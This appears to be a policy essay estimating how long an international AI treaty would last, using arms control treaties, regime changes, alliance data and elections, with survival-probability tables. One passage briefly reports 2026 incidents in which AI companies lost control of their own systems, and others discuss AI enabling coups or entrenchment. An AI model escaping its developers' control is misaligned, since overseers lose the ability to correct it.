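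The argument was tested on three cases: Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. These account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but they are still only three cases.

Governments sign arms control treaties mainly when monitoring is tolerable, so the first table mostly leaves out agreements that would have been hard to monitor. It may therefore be a poor guide to how long an AI agreement would last. New START's limits were comparatively easy to monitor because satellites can count missile silos and submarines. Satellites can also see data centers, but inspectors may have to look at commercial and military secrets to learn what the chips are computing. An AI agreement without such inspections would be easier to sign, but a party could secretly violate it without withdrawing, as the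 Soviet program shows.

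## Do treaties survive when regimes change?

States have both stayed in treaties and left them, with and without a change of regime. Drafters who worry about regime collapse often assume that a new regime would break its predecessor's promises. If that were always true, a treaty could never be safer than the regimes that signed it.

| | Treaty kept | Treaty dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Regime changed** | Iran and the NPT after 1979; Russia and START I after 1991 | Russia's alliances after the 1917 revolution; Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger leaving ECOWAS after coups |
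| **Regime unchanged** | Most treaty memberships in most years | North Korea and the NPT; the United States and the ABM and INF treaties |

### What new rulers keep and what they drop

The Shah's government ratified the NPT in 1970, and the Islamic Republic that overthrew him has stayed in the treaty for 47 years. It quickly dropped other commitments, leaving CENTO, a military alliance with Britain, Turkey and Pakistan, within weeks of taking power. But it kept a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States, and the two governments sued each other under it at the International Court of Justice. The United States ended that treaty after the court ruled against Washington in 2018, almost 40 years after the revolution.

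Iran has not always complied with the NPT, though. In 2003 international inspectors reported that it had hidden a uranium enrichment program for 18 years.

The Bolsheviks broke with the past more sharply. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) notes that the Bolsheviks renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917. In March 1918 they made a separate peace with Germany, although the Tsar's government had promised Britain and France not to. They had come to power promising to end the war, so any forecaster who took their program seriously could have expected this.

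Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. In January 2024, the three juntas jointly announced that they were leaving the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, describes the exit as a response to the sanctions ECOWAS had imposed on them. The juntas also accused ECOWAS of acting under foreign influence, and they ended defense agreements with France, the former colonial power.

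ECOWAS has rules against coups, so the juntas were in conflict with it from the day they took power. But Mali's junta kept the country in the bloc for more than three years after its first coup. A treaty limiting weapons or AI would probably not punish its members for coups, so a new junta would have one less reason to leave.

Regime change can also keep a country in a treaty. In 2016 Gambia's autocratic president, Yahya Jammeh, gave notice that his country would leave the ICC. He lost an election that December, and his successor cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect.

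In these cases, new rulers dropped agreements that tied them to the old regime's allies or penalized them for taking power, and kept agreements that were useful or undemanding. A new regime might drop an AI treaty because it would demand a lot, or keep it because it would limit rivals.

### Governments inherit treaties, but new states may not

Under international law, a treaty binds the state, not just the government that signed it. A new government therefore inherits its predecessor's treaties, whether it overthrew an elected government or replaced a dictatorship. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, applied this principle of continuity as arbitrator between Britain and Costa Rica. He ruled that Costa Rica could not disown a former dictator's acts merely because the dictator had taken power unconstitutionally.

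The rule gives other states a legal claim against a new regime, but no court could have made the Bolsheviks keep fighting Germany.

The law is less settled when the state itself breaks up. The 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties gives former colonies a "clean slate", so they can choose which of the old treaties to keep. When other states separate or dissolve, it generally holds each successor to the treaties that were in force on its territory. But few states have joined the convention, and neither the United States nor Russia has.

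Russia committed itself in 1991 to continue all Soviet agreements. Leeds and Savun write that the convention required this, but the convention did not take effect until 1996. Even if it had been in force, its rule would not have covered START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed but not yet ratified.

Applying the rule mechanically to the NPT could also have been dangerous. The Soviet Union had belonged to the treaty as a state entitled to nuclear weapons, and four of its successors had strategic nuclear weapons on their soil. If all four had inherited its status, the treaty would have had three more nuclear powers. Other governments instead accepted Russia as the continuation of the Soviet Union and pressed Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join as states without nuclear weapons.

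### Four nuclear successors to the Soviet Union

| State | Strategic warheads in 1991 | Joined the NPT | Last strategic warhead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Ukraine | 1,900 | December 1994 | June 1996 |
| Belarus | 100 | July 1993 | November 1996 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* gives these figures. Ukraine alone had more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined. Russia kept the launch codes. The other three states also held thousands of shorter-range warheads, and Russia removed these by the end of 1992.

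In May 1992 Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, whose text is in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Lisbon Protocol*. It changed very little of START I. The four former Soviet states became joint successors to the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty, and the parties agreed to read "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" in the treaty as the names of all four. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the NPT without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, their leaders promised to eliminate the strategic weapons on their territory within seven years.

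Russia's parliament then refused to let START I take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all joined the NPT. This gave each of them a veto, and Ukraine used its veto to bargain. According to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), Ukraine wanted four questions answered before it gave up the weapons: who would protect it, who would pay for the uranium in the warheads, who would pay to dismantle the missiles, and under what conditions the weapons would be eliminated.

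A deal between the Russian and Ukrainian presidents collapsed almost as soon as they announced it in September 1993. Two months later Ukraine's parliament approved START I but offered to give up only 42% of the warheads and 36% of the missiles and bombers. Some Ukrainian officials argued for keeping nuclear weapons to deter Russia. Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, thinks Washington's early fixation on the weapons may have raised their value as a bargaining chip.

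The United States then joined the negotiations, and the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in January 1994. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and the United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the process. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling its nuclear forces.

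In December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic pressure, and never to use nuclear weapons against it, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*. American officials wrote "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because they did not want a binding treaty that would need the Senate's approval.

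START I took effect on December 5, 1994, more than three years after its signing. The last nuclear warheads left Belarus nearly five years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Meets START I Obligations* (2001) reports that Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001, just before the treaty's deadline. The treaty survived the collapse of one of its two original parties and achieved its main goals.

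Russia broke its Budapest promises by annexing Crimea in 2014 and again by invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The START I commitments had survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, but the Budapest assurances failed under the same Russian constitution, with Boris Yeltsin making them and Vladimir Putin breaking them. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations seven months after losing Crimea. Any state asked to give up a dangerous capability in return for written assurances can now consider Ukraine's experience.

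A successor state's promise can also lose its value without any formal breach. When the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, President Alexander Lukashenko announced that Belarus would keep to it anyway, according to Minsk Dialogue (2026). Russia is now building a base in Belarus for missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

The Soviet case is encouraging for treaty drafters, but an AI agreement might not have the same advantages. Pifer credits the outcome partly to American money and to a solution that met each side's minimum demands, and he calls some of the circumstances unique. Ukraine and Russia both welcomed American mediation, and Ukraine needed Western help while its economy was shrinking.

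The weapons were also physical objects that inspectors could count and trains could carry away, whereas a successor state that inherited an advanced AI system could hand over one copy and keep another. An arrangement that took three years to negotiate and five to carry out would also be far too slow for a technology with a breakout time of months.

### What happened to alliances

Measuring how much regime change raises the risk that a treaty ends takes a large sample, because individual cases show only what can happen. The best available evidence comes from military alliances. Leeds and Savun studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989, and followed them to 2001. The numbers here are from the 2006 version of the study, which was published a year later as *Terminating Alliances*.

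Of the 304 alliances, 105 ended when a member violated or renounced them. Another 75 ended when both sides replaced them with an agreement containing different military obligations. 47 ended as planned, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence, as Austria did in 1938. The other 44 were still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by new agreements with the same main obligations.

Leeds and Savun used a Cox model, which estimates how much a given condition multiplies the risk that an alliance will end at any moment. They estimated the risk of each kind of ending separately. For each year of an alliance, they checked whether conditions had changed since it was signed. They counted a country's political institutions as changed if its score had moved at least two points on an 11-point scale of democracy or a similar scale of autocracy.

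| Condition | Effect on risk of violation or renegotiation | Effect on risk of violation alone |
|---|---|---|
| A member's political institutions have changed | +53% | +76% |
| A member's share of world power has changed by over 10% | +88% | +154% |
| A member has formed a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen by over 30% | +62% | +37% (could be chance) |
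| Each member that is a democracy | −43% | −55% |

The 76% figure is imprecise, as the data are compatible with anything from a 4% increase in risk to almost a tripling. About 2.7% of alliances were violated each year. If the risk is 2% a year while institutions stay the same, a 76% increase raises it to 3.5%. Over ten years, the chance of a violation would rise from 18% to 30%, so most alliances would still go without one, even after a regime falls.

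By the central estimates, a shift in power raised the risk of violation more than a change in institutions did. New outside alliances had the largest effect on early endings, but this is probably misleading, as the researchers point out, since some states look for a new ally because they already want to leave the old one.

An earlier study by the political scientist Scott Bennett looked for regime changes and alliance endings within the same five-year periods and found no statistically significant link between them. Leeds and Savun compared each year with the year of signing and separated violations from other endings. Their method better tests whether a new regime breaks promises, but the difference between the studies suggests that the result depends on how researchers measure change.

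The two-point threshold also includes political changes that most people would not call regime change. The results held at thresholds of one and three points, but the researchers did not estimate the effect of revolutions separately. A revolution like Russia's might raise the risk much more than the average change does.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, asked instead whether a new leader depended on different groups in society. A general who brings a rival faction to power would count as a change, but one backed by the same officers as his predecessor would not. They studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001 and found that a change in a leader's supporters made early abrogation more likely in nondemocracies but had no effect in democracies.

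This finding suggests that counting only regime changes would miss part of the risk in countries like China. The Communist Party could stay in power while a new leader with a different base of support reconsidered an AI agreement. Forecasters would also have to watch factions inside the party, which are harder to observe than coups.

Later tests mostly agree that democracies have steadier foreign policies than nondemocracies. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) found this in alliances, UN General Assembly votes and economic sanctions. In trade, both kinds of country tended to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over. Smith (2016) also found that new leaders shift a country's UN votes most in nondemocracies, where leaders depend on a small group.

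Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, offers two explanations. Democratic leaders need such large coalitions that successive leaders usually share many supporters, and legislatures, courts and officials can block or slow a leader who wants a sharp change. She describes trade as an issue that clearly divides winners from losers at home. A cap on AI would do the same, since it would cost some companies and investors a great deal. Trade may therefore be a better guide than alliances to how democracies would treat a cap.

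None of these studies covered arms control. Allies unite against a common threat, while parties to an arms treaty are often each other's main threat. A fall in outside danger weakens an alliance but would probably make an arms treaty easier to keep. The alliance results are therefore good evidence that treaties often outlive regimes, but weaker evidence of how often an AI treaty would.

### Elections

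Forecasts of regime change don't cover elections, which change who governs without changing the regime. Two American exits show how much elections can matter to whether a country stays in an agreement.

The Iran nuclear deal broke down without a change of regime in either Iran or the United States. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Four months earlier, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump, the next president, withdrew from it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. Joe Biden tried to revive the deal after he took office, but the talks failed.

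The United States has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change twice and left it twice:

| Date | President | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Barack Obama | The United States joins |
| June 2017 | Donald Trump | Trump announces a withdrawal |
| November 4, 2020 | Donald Trump | The withdrawal takes effect |
| February 19, 2021 | Joe Biden | The United States rejoins |
| January 20, 2025 | Donald Trump | Trump orders a second withdrawal |
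| January 27, 2026 | Donald Trump | The second withdrawal takes effect |

The Paris Agreement barred parties from giving notice of withdrawal in their first three years and required a year's wait after notice. As a result, Trump's first withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election, which he lost, and it lasted 107 days. The three-year bar had expired by 2025, so his second withdrawal took effect a year after he gave notice.

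A change of party in the White House is much easier to forecast than a coup. Since 1953 only one party has held the presidency for more than eight years in a row, the Republicans from 1981 to 1993. A president who signs a ten-year AI agreement should therefore expect a president of the other party to inherit it.

A successor may still keep the treaty. New START, which Obama signed, survived Trump's first term. Republican presidents both signed and withdrew from all three weapons treaties that the United States has left since 2000 (the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties), so hostility to the other party's agreements does not explain those exits.

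Democracies may also be less reliable treaty partners now than the alliance studies suggest. In a 2023 interview, Mattes pointed out that Trump never left NATO in his first term, despite his complaints about it. But she warned that polarization could leave too few centrist voters to hold presidents to steady policies, and that some leaders may want to undo whatever the other side did. The interview took place before Trump ordered the withdrawals of January 2026.

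*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) examines 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States withdrew from an international institution or ended its support. Institutions were more likely to survive if they had strong authority of their own or if other powerful states remained, and less likely to survive if the problem they addressed could not be solved without the United States.

The remaining members of the Paris Agreement strengthened its rules after Trump's first withdrawal. The Iran deal fell apart, partly because the United States restored its sanctions and pressured the other parties. An AI agreement would probably fare more like the Iran deal, because the United States would be a pivotal party.

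Neither the Iran deal nor the Paris Agreement had gone to the Senate for approval, but the evidence suggests that ratification may not bind later presidents. Leeds and Savun found that ratified alliances were no less likely to end in violation than informal ones, though they were harder to renegotiate. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and in 2026 Trump gave notice of withdrawal without asking the Senate.

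Some countries give parliament a say in leaving treaties. Zuccari finds that the African constitutions that regulate the power to leave treaties give it to the legislature, and he reads this as protection against political instability. In 2017, a South African court annulled the government's attempt to leave the ICC because parliament had not approved it. This protection works against a president who respects the courts but is much weaker after a coup. The Sahel juntas left ECOWAS on their own authority.

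Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) explains that American law is unclear on whether a president may withdraw from a treaty the Senate approved, and on whether a later president may rejoin it without a new vote. If a new vote is required, rejoining would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, even though leaving could take only a president's signature.

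## How long must an AI agreement last, and how likely is it to last that long?

Most arms treaties had no point at which their work would be finished, and governments kept them for as long as they seemed useful. An AI agreement would have to hold back the most advanced systems until people know how to build them safely, so it could fail by ending a few years too soon. The proposals imply that it would need to last anywhere from five years to several decades.

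### The periods the proposals name

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a treaty with an unlimited term. It sets no end date because nobody knows how hard it will be to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most of that work is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and MIRI wants researchers to solve it before anyone builds superintelligence. MIRI expects that a halt may have to last for decades. It concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but says that might not be enough.

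The halt could end once alignment researchers had a track record of several years of solving such problems and governments had strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want to deal with mass unemployment first. MIRI's *Summary* describes a review conference every three years, but the treaty would not lapse if the parties disagreed there. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's governing council, would both have to approve any amendment.

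*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for national laws that would stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. International institutions would then keep those laws from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI scenarios, wants a delay of about a decade. Its *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies would keep developing AI, but slowly and in the open. Thomas Larsen, one of the group's researchers, wants this development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

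Finke's period of five years, with an optional two more, is the shortest, but it is a minimum. During the first five years, a new organization would work out when the parties could safely raise the limit on computing power. If the parties accepted its conditions for doing so, some limit would presumably remain until AI developers met them.

According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher prefers a moratorium with no set length to a pause, because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas society has to decide to lift a moratorium.

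### Faster progress could shorten or lengthen the job

If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, it might take much less time. For example, if the research would take humans 20 years and AI tools tripled their speed, a treaty would have to last about seven years.

MIRI doubts that this would work. The first systems able to do such research might be too weak to solve the hardest problems quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to rely on the work of systems they did not yet know how to align.

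The AI Futures Project is more hopeful, and its reasons depend partly on how long it expects a treaty to survive. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the group's view that a full halt is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would do little for safety research, while a slowdown is better if the deal is unstable and more capable AI would be safe and helpful. The group suspects that even a well-designed halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", so it wants to use the time for research that needs better AI. The survival estimates below therefore affect the choice between a halt and a slowdown, as well as whether to seek a treaty at all.

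Faster progress could also lengthen the time an agreement must last, because a limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Its draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. If the trend continued, in a little over four years an unmonitored run could produce a system as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today, since 3^4.2 is about 100. If the computation needed fell sixfold each year, this would take about two and a half years.

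Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

For this reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computing power, but Finke's cap does not. If the same trend continued for five years, a training run at an unchanged cap would produce the same abilities as a run 243 times larger would today. Finke accepts that the cap would only slow AI progress. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap to hold AI at one level, and each reduction would give them a new reason to leave.

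### The chance of lasting that long

Suppose that an agreement has two pivotal parties, the United States and China, and that each has the same constant probability p of leaving in any year, independently of the other. The agreement survives T years only if neither leaves, and the chance of that is

(1 − p)^(2T)

| Proposal | Years | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke, without the extension | 5 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
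| Finke, with the extension | 7 | 87% | 75% | 49% |
| AI Futures Project | 10 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 | 67% | 45% | 13% |
| MIRI, if the halt takes three decades | 30 | 55% | 30% | 5% |

At an exit rate of 2% a year, a treaty would probably last five years but probably not 20. If AI tools shortened the work from 20 years to seven, the chance of finishing before anyone left would rise from 45% to 75%.

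These figures are all conditional on the treaty existing. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI Futures Project's researchers give their plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

### Which rate to believe

Across treaties in general, the exit rate is between 0.03% and 0.19% a year per membership, but most of those treaties require little of their members. The closest precedent for an AI agreement is the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which two rivals each gave up something they wanted. Each party's rate of formal exit from those treaties was 1.1% a year.

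That rate is too low for this purpose because it leaves out New START, which Russia suspended but never left. The relevant measure for an AI agreement is how long both parties to a treaty kept their commitments.

| Treaty | Years until it stopped working as agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 26 | The United States publicly accused Russia of cheating |
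| START I | 15 | It ran its full term |
| New START | 12 | Russia suspended its participation |

That makes three failures in 83 treaty-years, or 3.6% a year for a treaty and 1.8% for each party. The date of the INF failure is a matter of judgment, but using the American withdrawal in 2019 instead barely changes the result. Chance adds much more uncertainty, because with only three failures the true rate for each party could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.3% a year.

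The rate is similar for military alliances between two states. Members violated about 2.7% of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's data each year, or a little over 1.3% per member. A reasonable central estimate is therefore 2% a year for each party, with 1% as an optimistic estimate and 5% as a pessimistic one.

None of the three failures resulted directly from regime change. The Soviet collapse was the only undisputed regime change in either country, and all the treaties then in force survived it. Regime change would add to the 2%, but probably not much. If a large nuclear power has a 1% chance of regime change each year, and half of new regimes leave the treaty at once, the rate rises to 2.5% and the treaty's chance of surviving ten years falls from 67% to 60%.

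The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic about its own plan. Friedman reports that it sees about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This is equivalent to each of two parties having a 3.2% chance of failing each year. At that rate, the agreement would have a 14% chance of lasting 30 years. "Seriously impaired" covers more than exit or suspension, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

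The group also points out that treaties cannot last forever, and that the START treaties fell apart after thirty years. But START I and New START each lasted only 15 years, with a gap of just over a year between them. The two governments had to negotiate again to get the second treaty, and in 2026 they failed to replace it.

Two governments would also sign an AI treaty only if both were unusually alarmed or unusually friendly. The risk may therefore start below the historical average and rise as that alarm or friendliness fades. But the Washington–Moscow treaties began the same way, so their record already includes some of this effect.

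### More parties, and exits that set off other exits

MIRI expects the United States and China to be the only members of the governing council at first, and perhaps permanently. Other states might still be pivotal. Taiwan or the Netherlands could do great damage by leaving, because most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan with machines from a single Dutch company. According to Friedman, South Korea, Japan and the European Union would also bargain over their own interests.

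The next table keeps the rate at 2% a year for each party and changes only who matters.

| Pivotal parties | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two, which would only ever leave together | 82% | 55% |
| Two, independent | 67% | 30% |
| Two, plus eight others whose exits can set off theirs | 57% | 18% |
| Three, independent | 55% | 16% |
| Five, independent | 36% | 5% |

The agreement lasts longer in the first row than in the second because the same crises would make both countries leave, so there are fewer separate occasions for it to end than if each country had its own reasons. A war over Taiwan, for example, would count as one risk to the agreement, not two. In reality the United States and China would share some reasons to leave and not others, so the answer lies between the first two rows.

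Chain reactions make no difference when a treaty has only two parties and both are pivotal, because the first exit already defeats it. They matter when a smaller member's exit can lead a pivotal member to leave. In the third row, eight other states each have a 2% chance of leaving every year, and each exit has a 10% chance of making the United States or China leave too. That adds about 1.6 percentage points to the yearly risk.

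The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but one country's exit can prompt another's. Russia left the Open Skies treaty about a year after the United States did and gave the American exit as its reason. MIRI likewise worries that if one country withdrew and raced toward superintelligence, others might follow. A small state with many chips could therefore be more dangerous to the treaty than its size suggests, even if its own AI program never succeeded.

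### What it means not to know the rate

So far each calculation has used a single rate. Suppose instead that a drafter thinks the joint rate, the chance each year that at least one pivotal party leaves, is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The treaty's chance of lasting 30 years is 74% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one, so its overall chance is 48%. Using the average rate of 3% would give 40%.

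Uncertainty raises the estimated chance of survival, as it did for the country that might be stable or fragile. Over ten years, it raises the estimate only from 74% to 75%.

Uncertainty about a treaty's failure rate should not make the drafter more optimistic, because the drafter should also take the evidence into account. Three failures in 83 treaty-years are about 4.5 times as likely at a joint rate of 5% as at 1%. A drafter who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore give the higher one a probability of about 82%. The estimated chance that the treaty lasts 30 years then falls to 31%, close to the 30% from the central rate.

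The treaty's own survival would also be weak evidence for the lower rate. If a drafter thought the two rates equally likely and the treaty then lasted ten years, the chance that the lower rate was correct would rise only from 50% to 60%.

As with regimes, smaller differences take much more data to detect. Telling a joint rate of 1% a year from one of 2% with reasonable confidence would take about 900 treaty-years, and the Washington–Moscow treaties provided 83. Ten such treaties in force at once would take 90 years to provide enough data. The difference would matter well before then, because the chance of lasting 30 years is 74% at a 1% rate and 55% at a 2% rate.

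### Whether history is any guide

A skeptic can object that none of these rates apply to AI. No arms treaty has limited a technology that was as profitable as AI or improved as quickly, and China has never accepted a cap on its strategic weapons. AI might also change how governments rise and fall.

All of this is true, but drafters who ignore history are still assuming some rate of collapse or exit. A government that signs a treaty without an end date, and gives up its own program because it expects the others to comply for 30 years, is assuming a rate close to zero. The historical record is a better starting point. The risk also compounds whatever the rate is, so adding years or pivotal parties always lowers the chance of success.

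A treaty that worked would also make the past a better guide, because it would hold back the systems most likely to transform politics, but it would not hold back everything. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that, even under the AI Futures Project's slowdown, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, compared with roughly half today. A slowdown like that would still take both countries well outside historical experience within the treaty's first ten years.

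The objection is therefore strongest against the 20- and 30-year figures, and against agreements that let AI keep improving. Even then, it doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than the historical one. That depends on how AI would affect the stability of regimes and their reasons for staying in the treaty.

### Coups, unemployment and the prize for leaving

AI could make coups easier by reducing the need for willing soldiers. Soviet hard-liners had tanks in Moscow in August 1991, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Plotters who controlled autonomous weapons, or the software that ran the police and the ministries, would need fewer people to cooperate. MIRI expects that, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

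No known coup has worked this way, so the only evidence is that past plotters have often failed for lack of willing followers. The danger also depends on the treaty, because a strict agreement would probably forbid the systems that could replace an army or a civil service, while a looser one such as Finke's cap might allow them after a few years.

If AI tripled the risk of regime change in the earlier example, from 1% to 3% a year, each party's total rate would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%. The agreement's chance of lasting ten years would fall from 60% to 49%, and its chance of lasting 30 years would fall from 22% to 12%.

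Mass unemployment could also bring down governments, but the historical evidence is mixed. At the worst point of the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers and nearly a third of German ones were unemployed. Germany's democracy fell in 1933, while the United States elected a new president under the same constitution. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes break down more often when economic growth is slow, but AI might cause unemployment while the economy grows very quickly. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a "Citizen's Dividend", which would replace some of Americans' lost wages. It is hard to predict from any past case whether people who live on such payments would support the government that sets them.

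A stronger reason to expect a high exit rate is that states would have more to gain by leaving. A state that left the INF Treaty gained some missiles, whereas a state that left an AI treaty might gain a lasting military and economic lead, and could gain it quickly. On the AI Futures Project's default path, only about two months separate AI that outperforms the top human experts from superintelligence. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months.

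In Leeds and Savun's alliance data, a shift in a member's share of world power raised the risk of violation more than a change in its political institutions did. An AI treaty that worked as planned might cause such a shift. Friedman argues that the AI Futures Project's plan would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which would attract Beijing but might make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China would also lose less by leaving as it made more of its own advanced chips.

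Better algorithms would raise the temptation to cheat in secret. In the debate under the announcement of *AI 2040*, one participant asked how a deal could stay stable once both governments knew of an algorithm that could run superintelligence on modest hardware. Each could then use it without the other knowing, and would hold back only if it feared the result.

MIRI thinks any government should fear superintelligence. If it would kill everyone, no country would gain by building it first, so none would have reason to leave the treaty to do so. How much this discourages countries from leaving therefore depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe about it. A treaty could become fragile if one new leader concluded that the danger was exaggerated.

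### Surveillance, lock-in and fear

AI could also make regimes last longer. Friedman writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of managing social stability and strengthening the state. In Kuran's model, revolutions begin when a few people dare to protest before it is safe. A government that could use AI to find and arrest those people early might prevent a revolution.

Surveillance has protected rulers less reliably than this suggests. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees for 16 million people, and the regime still fell in 1989. In November 2022, protests against pandemic controls spread to many Chinese cities despite their dense camera networks, and the government soon dropped most of the controls. But the protests never seriously threatened the Communist Party's rule, and AI surveillance would be much cheaper than a large network of informers.

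A regime that lasts may still leave a treaty. The governments that left the ABM and INF treaties were secure, and an entrenched ruler has fewer domestic opponents who could object to an exit. If surveillance eliminated the risk of regime change in both countries, the chance of a treaty lasting 30 years would rise only from 22% to 30% in the example above. Surveillance would have less effect in the United States, where voters can replace the government.

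The treaty might itself entrench rulers, because governments would have to monitor chips and track researchers. MIRI admits governments could misuse these powers, but thinks continuing the race would concentrate power far more.

Some people worry that AI could lock institutions in place for centuries. Past regimes have ended partly because rulers died, followers lost faith and officials disobeyed, and AI systems that faithfully carried out a founder's instructions would do none of these things. In principle, two governments could use such systems to make a treaty nearly permanent. But they would need to trust the systems completely, and the treaty is needed because nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that deserves such trust. Lock-in is therefore a poor reason to expect a treaty to survive its first decades.

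The evidence for shared fear is stronger. Finke quotes Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban ten months after the crisis, and many states later accepted inspections of their nuclear sites that they might otherwise have refused.

Similar fear is spreading among people who build AI. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message after months of security scares and incidents in which they lost control of their own systems, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). But company staff would not decide whether a country stays in a treaty. Friedman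 argues that Chinese leaders might understand the danger fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an arrangement that exposed their research to foreigners.

American policy has also been unsteady. Fortune (2026) reported that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration restricted some advanced models and released others with few clear rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has an institution clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced AI. Without one, a government's level of concern could change with each new set of officials.

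Fear may also fade if the treaty succeeds. Incidents alarmed the companies in 2026, and a treaty that prevented more of them would remove the reminders of why it was needed. Fear of nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but it did not stop the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty or Russia from suspending New START.

### If the risk changes over time

Several of these effects would grow or shrink over time, which matters more for a long treaty than the starting rate does. The table starts with a joint risk of 2% in the first year, about the same as two parties at 1% each. In its three scenarios, the risk then stays constant, rises by a tenth of its value each year, or falls by a tenth.

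| Joint risk after the first year | Risk in year 30 | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth each year | 0.1% | 88% | 82% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 82% | 55% |
| Rises by a tenth each year | 32% | 72% | 3% |

The three treaties look much alike in the first ten years, and a forecaster watching one of them could not tell which course it would follow. After 30 years, one has probably survived and another has almost certainly ended.

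The risk of collapse would fall over time only if habits of cooperation, or fear, grew faster than the temptation to leave. There is little sign of this in the nuclear record, since the ABM and INF treaties failed after nearly three decades and New START after 12 years. The risk seems more likely to rise under an agreement that limits only computing power, because every improvement in algorithms makes cheating more rewarding and easier to hide. If a treaty also restrained research, and inspectors could tell whether researchers were complying, the risk might stay roughly level.

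## Which treaty designs depend least on stable signatories?

Drafters can do little to stop a government from falling or changing its mind, but they can limit the damage by choosing treaty terms that would still work if that state stopped cooperating or no longer existed, rather than terms that depend on its continued obedience.

### What a departing state must do

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty's exit clause differs sharply from the ones that MIRI and Finke propose.

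| | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, extendable by 2 | Unlimited |
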